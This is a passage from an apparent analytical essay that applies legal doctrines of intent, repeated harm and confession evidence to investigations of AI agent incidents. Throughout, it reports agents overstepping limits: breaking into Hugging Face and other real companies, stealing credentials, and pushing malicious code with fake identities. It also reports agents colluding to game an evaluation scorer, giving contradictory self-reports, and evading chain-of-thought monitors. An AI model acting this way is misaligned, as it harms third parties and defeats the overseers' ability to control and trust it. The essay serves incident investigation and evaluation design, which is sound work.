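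The court accepted that Serb forces had killed and seriously injured many Croats in the early 1990s, and that these were acts of the kinds listed in the Genocide Convention. But it concluded that the forces had aimed to drive Croats out of the territory. They had expelled many people they could have killed. Serbia's counterclaim, about Croatia's 1995 offensive against the Serbs, also failed because the court did not find genocidal intent.

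The standard came up again in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, which concerns Myanmar's treatment of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom jointly urged the court not to set the threshold so high that findings of genocide would be nearly impossible. The court heard arguments on the merits in January 2026.

One difficulty is that an actor can have two purposes at once, so proof of one doesn't rule out the other. An army may want both to seize land and to destroy the people on it. Similarly, an AI agent that breaks into a company's computers may want both to pass a test and to hurt the company. Wanting to pass the test is enough to explain the break-in, but it doesn't prove that the agent had no wish to hurt the company.

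### Steps that would be useless without the harm

Preparation is evidence of purpose only for the end it specifically serves. To find that end, an investigator can ask whether each step would still have been worth taking if the harm were never going to happen. Cole's plan to implicate the gun's owner required a killing, so it is good evidence that he meant to kill. The same inference can't be drawn from Craig's search for a woman, which would have been worth making even without the harm.

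Suppose again that an agent destroys a company's customer records. If it first measured how much space the records occupied, it may have been trying to free disk space. If it first disabled the backups, that is hard to explain unless it wanted the records to stay lost. Finding out where the records were stored would be useful for either plan, so it is weak evidence of the agent's purpose.

The investigator has to judge usefulness by what the agent believed. Someone who pours what he thinks is poison into a rival's coffee has shown his purpose even if it is sugar. Harm that serves only as a means still counts as purposeful, as it does under the Code.

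The absence of such steps is much weaker evidence. Pushing someone off a cliff takes no preparation, and neither does running a destructive command that is already available.

### How the agents came to attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must attack a practice program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a "flag". Most of the agents involved in the incident ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

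METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened. On July 8 an agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help in a software store that all the agents shared. Other agents found it and replied. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

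According to Greenblatt, the agents took only about four hours to develop a universal cheat, a way to work out the flags without attacking the practice programs. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. So they spent the next few days looking for ways to make a cheat look legitimate. One agent coordinated the work and sent out hundreds of assignments.

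Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of earlier test runs or clues about the scorer. One of them found working Hugging Face credentials on July 10, and the agents began extracting files from the company's servers the next morning. About 700 agents eventually took part. OpenAI reports that they gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, took credentials, and downloaded private data and four private code repositories.

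METR understands that OpenAI never ran the check the agents feared, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had already worked out. Their mistake about the scorer made the attack pointless, but it doesn't change what they were trying to do.

### The case for a "byproduct"

In OpenAI's account, the agents' actions were unintended and "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". Its best evidence is about which tasks brought agents to the message board. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed there. This means that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

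(0.93 / 0.22) / (0.07 / 0.78) ≈ 47

Nearly all of the tasks the agents discussed were ones they couldn't solve, which would be hard to explain if they had simply wanted to attack other companies. Time may explain part of this, however. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked, and an agent that solves its task quickly has less opportunity to find it. The figures are therefore better evidence of how agents ended up on the board than of what each one wanted from Hugging Face.

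METR looked at that question more directly. It had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label their apparent reasons, allowing more than one each:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting at the scorer or learning about it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier runs | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
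| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Damaging Hugging Face isn't on the list. But METR had no time to check the labels closely, and it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for the analysis. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, so it might have missed a worse motive.

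The choice of victim supports the same inference as the labels. Hugging Face hosts datasets and models, including ones related to security tests, so it was a sensible place to look for answers. In May, during training, an agent that couldn't find a file it needed had already searched Hugging Face with someone else's exposed credentials, because it thought its exercise might have come from there. In July the agents also used other companies' services when these were convenient. The agent that coordinated much of the cheating hoped Hugging Face's infrastructure was connected to the practice programs. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection, but its transcript ends soon afterward, so it may just have run out of time.

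Some agents also passed up opportunities to do more damage. One found that it could reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines but held off because of "huge ethical risks", though it kept using the stolen credentials. Another wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but worried that this would be manipulative and asked the message board for consent. METR reports that ethical concerns stopped the plan. Like the expulsions in *Croatia v. Serbia*, this restraint suggests that destruction was not the aim, but these are only a few examples from an attack involving hundreds of agents.

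### The case for purpose

The agents needed to break into Hugging Face's systems to get the information they were looking for, so "byproduct" is a poor description of the break-in itself. OpenAI reports that one agent built a tool for controlling Hugging Face's servers remotely. Such a tool is useless without access to the servers, so building it is strong evidence of a purpose to gain and keep that access. The agents chose the attack, so OpenAI's "unintended" is accurate only if it means that OpenAI didn't intend it.

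The attack also fits several items on the Code's list. The agents searched for a way in, explored the systems and collected credentials that they had no lawful reason to hold. They divided the work into "lanes", and some agents assigned tasks to others. The exercise gave them a lawful reason to attack the practice programs, but not Hugging Face.

Many agents also understood that they weren't authorized to hack Hugging Face. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no case in which an agent concluded that the hacking was an intended part of its task. Anthropic's evidence on Opus 4.7 was less clear, because that model mostly believed it had permission. One agent called another's activity malicious and decided to stay out of it, so an agent on the board could recognize the problem and act on it.

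The length of the planning is limited evidence of a purpose to attack Hugging Face, because most of the planning concerned the scorer and began before the agents had any access to Hugging Face. Once they had a way to extract files, hundreds of them switched to the attack within hours. An investigator who counted all the days of coordination as planning against Hugging Face would make the mistake that the California court avoided with Craig. The relevant planning is what the agents did to get into the company and move further through its systems.

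The agents also had aims beyond solving their own tasks. Two-thirds of those in METR's sample showed a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. An agent like that may break into a system because the access could be useful to someone later, so its next target is harder to predict than if it only wanted to solve its own task.

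### Which label fits which element

The two descriptions conflict only if one label has to cover the whole incident. Taken element by element, most of the disagreement disappears:

| Element | Likely level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into Hugging Face's systems | Purpose | The plan required it |
| Copying private data | Purpose | The agents were looking for private records |
| Lack of permission | Knowledge, for many agents | They wrote that the attack was out of scope |
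| Disruption and cleanup costs for Hugging Face | Knowledge or recklessness | The plan didn't need them, but they were easy to foresee |
| An earlier outage at OpenAI | Recklessness or negligence | It was no use to the agents |

The cleanup costs are the best fit for "byproduct". The agents gained nothing from them, and would have done better if Hugging Face had never noticed the intrusion, because the company eventually locked them out. But a model that can take over production servers surely has the information to work out that the owner will have to investigate and replace its credentials. It knew this would happen only if it expected Hugging Face to find out. If it thought it might go unnoticed, it was at most reckless about those costs, and only if it was aware of the risk.

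*Gilbertson* is a reason not to infer more than a purpose to get in. That purpose doesn't show that the agents intended any particular amount of damage, and the power to delete a company's machines doesn't show an intent to delete them. To infer such an intent, an investigator would need evidence of a step that made sense only if Hugging Face lost something, like disabling the backups in the invented example.

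The earlier outage happened on July 4, when, according to OpenAI, agents sent so much traffic through its shared software store that it stopped working. The outage gained the agents nothing, and it led OpenAI to take down the store they were using to communicate. A few days later, other agents tried to crash their own practice programs, hoping that the system would replace them with versions they had altered. These agents sought the crash as a means to that end. A log might record both events simply as a service going down because of an agent's activity.

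Stealing credentials and then building a tool to control the servers would support an inference of purposeful access even under the standard from *Croatia v. Serbia*, since it is hard to think of another reasonable explanation. The same steps would not support an inference of purposeful damage under that standard, because the search for information also explains them.

### Moving the answers elsewhere

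Investigators could test this reading by replaying the run from the point where an agent decides to attack Hugging Face, with an added message saying that the scorer's code is on a public page. An agent that wants the code should go to the page. If it attacks Hugging Face anyway, it wants something else there, which might be the company's other data, more access for the group or the damage itself.

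They could then separate access from damage. In the first version, the agent could read everything it wanted without affecting any service. In the second, it would have to knock a service offline to get the same information. An agent that took the information in the first version but stopped in the second would be willing to trespass but not to cause an outage. One that went ahead in both would be willing to cause an outage to get the information. One that caused an outage even in the first version would show an interest in the outage itself.

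METR couldn't run such tests on the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. METR could question GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model accounted for only a small share of the agents.

After the incident, OpenAI tested the models on ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions from its coding product, which encourage staying within bounds. In these preliminary tests, the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell to less than 1 percent of its previous level. This suggests that they were not set on breaking in, since an agent with that aim should not give it up so easily. But the models may have obeyed the instructions while keeping the same aims. Replays with the answers moved elsewhere would be better evidence, because they would remove the agents' reason for attacking without telling them to stop.

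## What repeated harm proves

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs of one exercise. The company's name nearly matched that of the exercise's fictional target. Someone who didn't know this might suspect that the model had singled the company out, because accidents don't usually happen to the same victim four times.

The legal doctrine of chances holds that one misfortune may well be an accident, but a series of similar ones is improbable unless somebody is causing them.

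### The drowned brides

The classic case is *R v Smith* (1915), in which George Joseph Smith stood trial in England for murdering his wife Bessie Munday, who had died in her bath. The prosecution also told jurors that two women he married later had died in their baths. According to Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' *R v Smith (“Brides in the Bath case”)* (1915), the women died soon after marrying Smith and making financial arrangements that would benefit him if they died. The Court of Criminal Appeal held that jurors could hear about all three deaths, because it was unlikely that all three women had drowned by accident.

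In the American case *United States v. Woods* (1973), prosecutors charged Martha Woods with murdering Paul, an infant in her care. Their expert could say only that someone had probably smothered him, so it wasn't certain that anyone had committed a crime. According to Quimbee's *United States v. Woods*, the prosecutors then introduced evidence that seven other young children had died in her care since 1945, in circumstances that suggested smothering. The jury convicted her, and a divided federal appeals court upheld the conviction.

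In both cases, jurors were choosing between innocence and murder. A man could hardly drown three wives through carelessness, so once jurors had ruled out accident, purpose was almost the only explanation left. With AI agents, ruling out accident usually leaves recklessness as a possible explanation too.

### The bar on character evidence

American courts restrict this kind of evidence. Rule 404(a)(1) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, reprinted in OpenCasebook's *The Fourth Exception to the General Rule*, forbids using someone's character to prove that he acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. A prosecutor can't use a man's two earlier burglaries to argue that he is the burgling type and so probably committed a third. Jurors might give the earlier burglaries too much weight, or convict him because they think he deserves punishment for them. One federal appeals court wrote in 1972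 that a trial is practically over once jurors hear of earlier convictions.

Rule 404(b) bars evidence of other crimes and wrongs when it is used to prove character, but lets prosecutors use it for other purposes, such as proving intent, a plan, knowledge, or the absence of mistake or accident. Imwinkelried's *Admitting Evidence of an Accused's Uncharged Misconduct* reports that Rule 404(b) generates more published opinions than any other provision of the Federal Rules of Evidence. It also examines whether a defendant must claim that an uncharged incident was an accident before a judge can consider whether it is part of a suspicious coincidence.

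Scholars disagree about whether the permitted use differs from the forbidden one. Sean Sullivan tries to show that the doctrine of chances can work without reasoning about a person's propensities, and Rothstein replies to him in *Comment*. In *Woods*, such reasoning is hard to avoid. The other deaths make it more likely that the defendant smothered Paul largely because someone who has smothered several children is more likely than most people to smother another.

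The bar on character evidence is much less useful when the defendant is an AI model. It protects people from being punished for their character instead of their actions, but a model won't be imprisoned, and investigators usually want to understand its character.

A grader who knows that Mythos 5 has a bad record may still interpret an ambiguous transcript too harshly. Investigators could reduce this problem by hiding the model's name from graders. They would also need evidence from a particular run to decide what the agent was aware of during it.

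### Accident, recklessness and purpose in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, shows how much a repeated harm should change an investigator's mind. In its odds form, it compares two explanations, H₁ and H₂:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

E is the evidence. The left-hand side is the odds after seeing the evidence, and the first bracket is the odds before seeing it. The second bracket, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the evidence is if H₁ is true than if H₂ is true.

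Suppose an AI agent does three unrelated jobs and destroys a company's customer records in each. It may be a careful agent that had accidents, a reckless agent, or one that destroys the records on purpose. The table uses invented figures for how likely each explanation is at the start and how often each kind of agent would destroy records. To keep the arithmetic short, it leaves out knowledge, where an agent knows it will destroy records as a side effect. Such an agent would be at least as likely as a reckless one to repeat the harm.

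| Explanation | Probability at the start | Chance of harm in each job | After one harmful job | After three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 90% | 2% | 31% | 0.1% |
| Recklessness | 9% | 40% | 61% | 82% |
| Purpose | 1% | 50% | 8% | 18% |

The repetition practically eliminates accident. Each harmful job is 20 times likelier from a reckless agent than from a careful one, so after three of them the odds of recklessness over accident are

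(0.09 / 0.90) × (0.40 / 0.02)³ = 800

or 800 to 1. The odds of purpose over recklessness change much less:

(0.01 / 0.09) × (0.50 / 0.40)³ ≈ 0.22

Purpose is still less than a quarter as likely as recklessness. A reckless agent repeats the harm too, because it keeps meeting similar obstacles and taking similar risks. With these figures, it would take ten harmful jobs in a row to make purpose as likely as recklessness. If the reckless agent also did harm in 50 percent of jobs, no amount of repetition would distinguish purpose from recklessness.

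### The Sally Clark case

The calculation multiplies the probabilities for the three jobs, which is correct only if the jobs are independent, meaning that for a given kind of agent, what happens in one job doesn't affect the chances in the others. Sally Clark, an English solicitor, went to prison after an expert witness wrongly assumed independence.

Clark's two baby sons died in 1996 and 1998, and in 1999 a jury convicted her of murdering both. The pediatrician Roy Meadow had testified that the chance of two cot deaths (sudden, unexplained deaths of infants) in a family like hers was about 1 in 73 million. The figure came from squaring the estimated chance of one:

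(1 / 8,543)² ≈ 1 / 73,000,000

But brothers share genes and a home, so whatever makes one cot death likely may make a second likely too. The figure is also easy to mistake for the probability that Clark was innocent. It is also very rare for a mother to murder two babies, so jurors needed to compare the probability of that with the probability of two cot deaths.

The mathematician Ray Hill later estimated that cot deaths outnumber infant homicides by about 17 to 1 for single deaths and about 9 to 1 for double deaths. By these estimates, the second death less than doubled the odds of homicide, and cot death was still the more likely explanation. The Court of Appeal quashed Clark's convictions in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results. The court indicated that the statistic alone would probably have been enough reason to quash them.

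### Runs that share a flaw

AI runs can be even more closely related than brothers, because they often share a model, a prompt and any mistake in the task's setup. Sharing a model is fine if investigators are studying that model's disposition, but a shared mistake can make a careful model look dangerous.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that all three jobs in the example used a template with a note saying, wrongly, that the folder holds only scratch files. Any agent that reads the note will empty the folder. The chance of three harmful jobs from a careful agent is now

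0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02³ ≈ 0.05

instead of 0.000008. The flaw also makes harm likelier from the other two kinds of agent, but not by nearly as much. After three harmful jobs, the probability of accident is 79 percent, compared with 0.1 percent when the jobs were independent.

One run can also affect the next. Opus 4.7 found user accounts with names like "ctf@example.com" at the company it attacked. Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left them. Such accounts could have made the site look even more like part of a capture-the-flag exercise to the model in the next run.

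Dependence also matters within a single run. In replays lasting up to ten actions, the internal research model broke off its attack on a real company only 5.5 percent of the time. If it had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have a 94 percent chance of stopping within 500 actions. But if whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, it might never stop. Anthropic is unsure which is closer to the truth.

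### Nine runs out of 43

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models worked on security challenges in simulated networks. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to approve the code. A human reviewer caught it, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

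Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to Mythos 5, which completed 43 runs in total. The tenth was one of 35 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had no such runs among their 44.

If a careful model strayed out of bounds by accident in 2 percent of runs, and the runs were independent, the chance of nine or more such runs out of 43 would be about 1 in 6 million. But this figure, like the one at Clark's trial, rests on a false assumption of independence. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them.

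Some of the prompts were also faulty because they barred the agent from a network that the intended solution required. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to use the forbidden network in 7 of its 10 runs with this fault. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI listed came from one agent's sustained effort, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

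The faulty prompts can't fully explain this behavior, because AISI found that Mythos 5 sometimes acted this way even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly. The other models did this much less often, which also suggests a cause specific to Mythos 5, unless the faulty prompts went mostly to that model. So accident is a poor explanation for all nine runs, even without the 1 in 6 million figure. But the count doesn't show that Mythos 5 wanted to harm anyone, and AISI concluded that it was trying to complete its task.

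### Repeating the test in simulation

Both organizations then tested more models in simulations, where no real person could be harmed. AISI's study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), used 100 varied scenarios so that no single faulty prompt could account for the results. It measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. Anthropic based each model's results on 150 runs of an exercise with no permitted solution, and counted any severely harmful action, including faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting malicious software and breaking into a third party's system.

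| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: any severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Mythos 5 is the worst in both columns, so it is hard to attribute its behavior to AISI's original prompts alone. The gap between the columns for the newer models shows how much a rate depends on what evaluators count and how they set up the test. Anthropic warns that its rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because the AI running the simulation was trying to provoke misbehavior. The AISI scenarios also still shared some features. For example, every model started from a summary of failed attempts, which may push a model toward desperate measures.

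A run without harm isn't necessarily evidence of care, either. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't go through with an attack, the main explanation in their reasoning was usually a practical barrier, such as being unable to create an account. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but it might have if that had been easier.

### Did the newer models improve?

Anthropic thinks changes to its training may explain why Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did better. Järviniemi and colleagues can't rule out that the newer models behaved better because they recognized they were being tested. The possibility of a test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2 percent of AISI's runs, but much more often in the reasoning of the newer Claude models.

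A model that suspects somebody is grading its conduct has a reason to behave well, but one that thinks its targets are fake may see no harm in attacking them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of AISI's runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32 percent.

In Anthropic's simulations, the newer models did severe harm only when they had stated that the environment was simulated. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5 did, and were less likely to do harm even when they reached it. Improved models would behave this way, but so might models that suspected their conduct was being tested.

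More clean runs of the same kind won't settle the dispute, because a model that is always careful and one that is careful only when tested are about equally likely to produce them (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

Anthropic's own measurements of test awareness provide a rough check. For its automated audits, Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity and counts the transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the share as 32 percent for Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 43 percent for the later Mythos 5.2.

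Suppose that awareness also stopped Mythos 5.1 from attacking in 35 percent of AISI's runs, and that it otherwise behaved just like Mythos 5. It would still have tried to deliver malicious code in about 39 percent of runs:

0.65 × 60% = 39%

The actual figure was 0.3 percent, which suggests at least some of the improvement is real. But AISI's scenarios may have been much easier to recognize than Anthropic's audits, and the tools may miss some awareness. As cheema complains, Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no indication of how, or how much, awareness changes the model's behavior. AISI could take a newer model and compare the runs in which it voiced no suspicion with the rest, although a model may have suspicions it doesn't write down.

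### What to vary between runs

The drownings of the three brides were good evidence of purpose partly because they happened in different houses in different towns, while the husband and his financial interest stayed the same. But in AI tests the task usually stays the same too, so a reckless agent has the same reason to do harm every time.

Evaluators can change that by varying whether the harm is any use to the agent. Suppose the agent that destroyed the customer records does some jobs with plenty of disk space. A reckless agent would have little reason to empty the folder, so it might destroy the records in only 2 percent of these jobs, while an agent that wanted them gone would still do so in 50 percent. Each harmful job would now be 25 times likelier from the second agent. Starting from the original odds of 1 to 9, three in a row would make the odds of purpose over recklessness about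 1,700 to 1:

(0.01 / 0.09) × (0.50 / 0.02)³ ≈ 1,700

With a full disk, the same three harmful jobs had left purpose less likely than recklessness.

This test would miss an agent that purposely destroys the records as a means of getting disk space, because the agent wouldn't need the space during the test. To catch it, evaluators could fill the disk again and vary whether deleting the scratch files alone would free enough space. An agent that destroys the records much more often when it needs the space they take up is probably destroying them as a means of getting that space.

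Anthropic built a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face in which the agent could get the hidden data only by breaking in, and was told in the prompt that exploiting an unrelated weakness wouldn't count. None of Anthropic's released models, including Mythos 5, attacked. A model that wanted to break into other companies as an end in itself would have had little reason to hold back, though the models may also have taken the prompt as an order not to attack.

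AISI replayed the original incident from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and edited the model's summary of its work to suggest or state that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. AISI tried 16 such edits, and Mythos 5 still attacked in every replay. This is much better evidence against an honest mistake than 16 more runs with the original summary would have been. When AISI added a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack, the model attacked in only 3 of 25 replays, which counts against a fixed wish to harm the maintainer. The attack was still purposeful as a means to an end, because Mythos 5 needed the maintainer to accept the code.

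For Opus 4.7, it would be most useful to vary the fictional company's name in a simulation that includes several real businesses. If the model attacks whichever business has the matching name, the name explains why it attacked one company four times. If it keeps attacking the original company after the names no longer match, it has some other reason for choosing it.

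## Reasoning text, confessions and concealment as evidence

AISI could find out what influenced Mythos 5's actions by editing its summary and running it again. Detectives can't rerun a suspect, so they ask him what he was thinking. Jurors find confessions very persuasive, and American courts limit how much a conviction can rely on one. People who investigate AI agents need a similar limit, because transcripts are full of the agents' own accounts of what they were doing and why.

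### The goggles case

The limit comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Opper v. United States* (1954). Opper supplied goggles for Air Force survival kits. The Air Force rejected them, then reconsidered after an employee named Hollifield argued for them. Opper told the FBI that he had given Hollifield $1,000 in cash and later another $200, but insisted the money was a loan to help with a mortgage. He had no receipt and didn't know whether Hollifield owned a home.

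In *Opper*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that when a suspect admits an essential fact after the crime, the prosecution needs "substantial independent evidence" that the admission is trustworthy. Overeager investigators or the strain of being under suspicion can distort a confession. A phone call from Hollifield's home, a check for $1,000 and a plane ticket in Hollifield's name all supported Opper's admission that he had paid Hollifield. They did not show that Hollifield had done anything in return, so the prosecution had to prove that entirely from other evidence. It did, and the Court upheld the conviction. In a tax case decided with *Opper*, the Court required corroboration for every element that rests on admissions alone.

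The rule covers excuses as well as confessions. The government argued that a suspect who explains himself is under less pressure than one who confesses, but the Court thought that being under suspicion makes both kinds of statement questionable.

The Court had said in an earlier case that statements made before a crime have "none of the inherent weaknesses of confessions or admissions after the fact". An AI agent writes its reasoning before each action, so on this view the reasoning deserves more trust than the answers the agent gives investigators later. The argument is weaker for an agent that expects someone to read its reasoning, because it may already be explaining itself to that reader as it writes.

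### False explanations

Jurors may also count a false explanation against a defendant, since an innocent person usually has no need to invent one. But people also lie for other reasons, such as shame or a wish to strengthen a true defense. Under the English case *R v Lucas* (1981), a lie supports the prosecution only if other evidence shows that it was a lie, it concerned an issue that matters to the case, and the defendant told it deliberately, because he knew he was guilty and feared the truth.

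When Mythos 5 admitted that its actions might do harm and investigators asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the admission more than half the time. Anthropic points out that at least one of the two answers can't have been an honest report of what the model believed. The contradiction would not satisfy the English test, because Anthropic found no evidence that the model was aware of being dishonest, and a witness can also contradict himself out of confusion or eagerness to please.

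### Does the reasoning text reflect the reasons?

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether models' reasoning text discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. In the rest, the models usually justified the answer some other way.

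These are old models, and following a hint takes little reasoning. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) argues that reasoning text is much more informative when a model has to use it to work something out. A model can follow a hint without mentioning it, but it can't easily do a long calculation without writing it out. In their experiments, models needed considerable help to hide such reasoning.

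So some parts of a transcript deserve more trust than others. Mythos 5 had to work out how to get an account and publish its package, and its reasoning text is good evidence of that plan. It did not have to write that the internet was simulated to do this. That remark may have been a real premise or just an excuse, and the commands that followed would have been the same in either case.

### Confessing to what another model did

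A model's confession can be even less informative than its reasoning. Anthropic gave nine models the transcripts of three of the break-ins, cut off just after a key decision, and asked whether the reasoning so far had been biased. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 always or almost always admitted bias on all three, although other models had written the transcripts. Mythos 5, which had written one of the transcripts, admitted bias on it only about 23 percent of the time.

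The newer models judged a text in front of them, as any reader could. They may well have been right about the bias, but they can't have been remembering it, because they had not done the reasoning. Police test a confession by looking for details that only the culprit would know, and an answer based on the transcript is unlikely to contain any.

Opus 4.7's concession that it had no permission to enter the real company's site has the same weakness, and it also came in answer to a leading question. In one reply, Opus 4.7 also said it had probably deleted a real user's record. An investigator can check part of that statement against the log, which contains the command, much as the canceled check supported Opper's story. But the investigator can't use the log to confirm that Opus 4.7 knew at the time that it lacked permission.

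### The account that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's July account of the break-ins, which relied on what Claude had written about a simulation, would have failed the test in *Opper*. The company withdrew the account in September, explaining that it had limited time for analysis because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

The company did not replace the claim with its opposite, that the models had known the truth. That was sensible, because an uncorroborated statement can still be true. Mythos 5 used a test card on a real payment page, which is independent evidence that it meant at least some of what it wrote.

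Automated monitors can make the same mistake that Anthropic's staff made in July. The company has built monitors that read an agent's chain of thought after a run and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. When tested on the incidents, they caught the others but missed Mythos 5's, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated and to conclude that nobody was being harmed. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught this behavior reliably.

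### The private note

People often say more when they think the police aren't listening. Anthropic tried something similar with Mythos 5 by describing a follow-up question as a private note that the operators would not read. The share of answers acknowledging possible real-world harm rose from 13 to 27 percent. Anthropic suggests that the model suppresses such concerns when communicating with humans, though it says the effect is not large.

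Another explanation is that the promise of privacy hints that an admission is expected. Someone who says "this stays between us" usually expects to hear something embarrassing, and a model may supply it. Evaluators could test this by asking the same private question in an exercise that really is sealed off from the internet. If the admissions double there too, the wording is probably responsible. Fear of being overheard explains at most a small part of Mythos 5's denials, since 73 percent of the private answers still acknowledged no harm.

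Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of answers given right after dangerous actions, compared with 17 percent of answers given after other actions. One would expect this from a model that rationalizes what it has just done, but the difference is small, and Anthropic calls it only weakly suggestive.

### Readings of internal activity

Anthropic used the two tools that interpret a model's activations to look for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down. The template lens found activity associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated without using such words, compared with 8.2 percent in similar control text.

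Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in plain English. Mythos 5 referred explicitly to a simulation in 234 of its actions. In 44 of these, or 19 percent, the autoencoders' description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text suggested it. For example, while the model was writing about a simulated checkout page, the autoencoders described a real one.

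The autoencoders that produced these descriptions sometimes make things up, so the descriptions are not a reliable record of the model's unstated thoughts. The page was also genuine, so a description of it as real may reflect how the page looked more than what the model believed. The 19 percent would be easier to interpret alongside the figure for a model that was correctly describing a simulation.

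Anthropic also applied the autoencoders to 2,430 follow-up answers in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. It found a stable sign of rationalization in 103 of them, about 4 percent. One description described the model as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic suggests an innocent reading here too. The phrase may just describe the answer, since the model was arguing that its situation was simulated and would probably have continued afterward.

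For the internal research model, the autoencoders gave a consistent sign of rationalization at one point in the run, after the model had established that its internet access was real and while it was still looking for reasons to carry on. Otherwise, they gave no evidence that it was hiding doubts in its reasoning. Anthropic found no reliable sign of rationalization when the model answered follow-up questions by accepting that its targets were real and stopping. This makes it less likely that the autoencoders indicate rationalization everywhere.

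Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 readings inconclusive on their own. They support the same conclusion as the contradictory answers and the private note, but several weak signs are not much stronger evidence than one if the same thing could have caused them all. A model that merely associates payment pages and package sites with the real world might produce most of these results without believing it was on the real internet.

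### Four steps from running to guilt

Conduct after a crime can also resemble a confession. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, quotes an earlier description of flight as "an admission by conduct". That description comes from *United States v. Myers* (1977), in which the Fifth Circuit broke the argument from flight to guilt into four inferences:

1. The defendant's behavior was flight.
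2. He fled because he was conscious of guilt.
3. His guilt concerned the crime charged.
4. He was in fact guilty of that crime.

The Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Jerome Jackson* (1978) shows how the chain of inference can fail. Jurors had convicted Jackson of distributing heroin. When drug agents knocked on his front door to arrest him, he ran out the back, and he said he was going to walk his dog. The court didn't believe him, because he was wearing only pants in Chicago in February. If the court had believed him, the chain would have failed at its first step.

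The second step fails when innocent people run. The court quoted an 1896 decision in which the U.S. Supreme Court observed that some flee because they are afraid of being taken for the culprit or don't want to be witnesses. The Supreme Court held that it was misleading to tell jurors that flight is a silent admission.

The Seventh Circuit reversed Jackson's conviction because of the third step. He ran three and a half months after the sale, and nothing suggested that he knew the agents had come about it, so he might have been worried about something else. Myers had an obvious reason to worry about another crime. According to Quimbee's *United States v. Myers*, he was a suspect in a Florida bank robbery and then robbed a bank in Pennsylvania before he was seen in California. If he ran from officers there, he could have been thinking of the Pennsylvania robbery.

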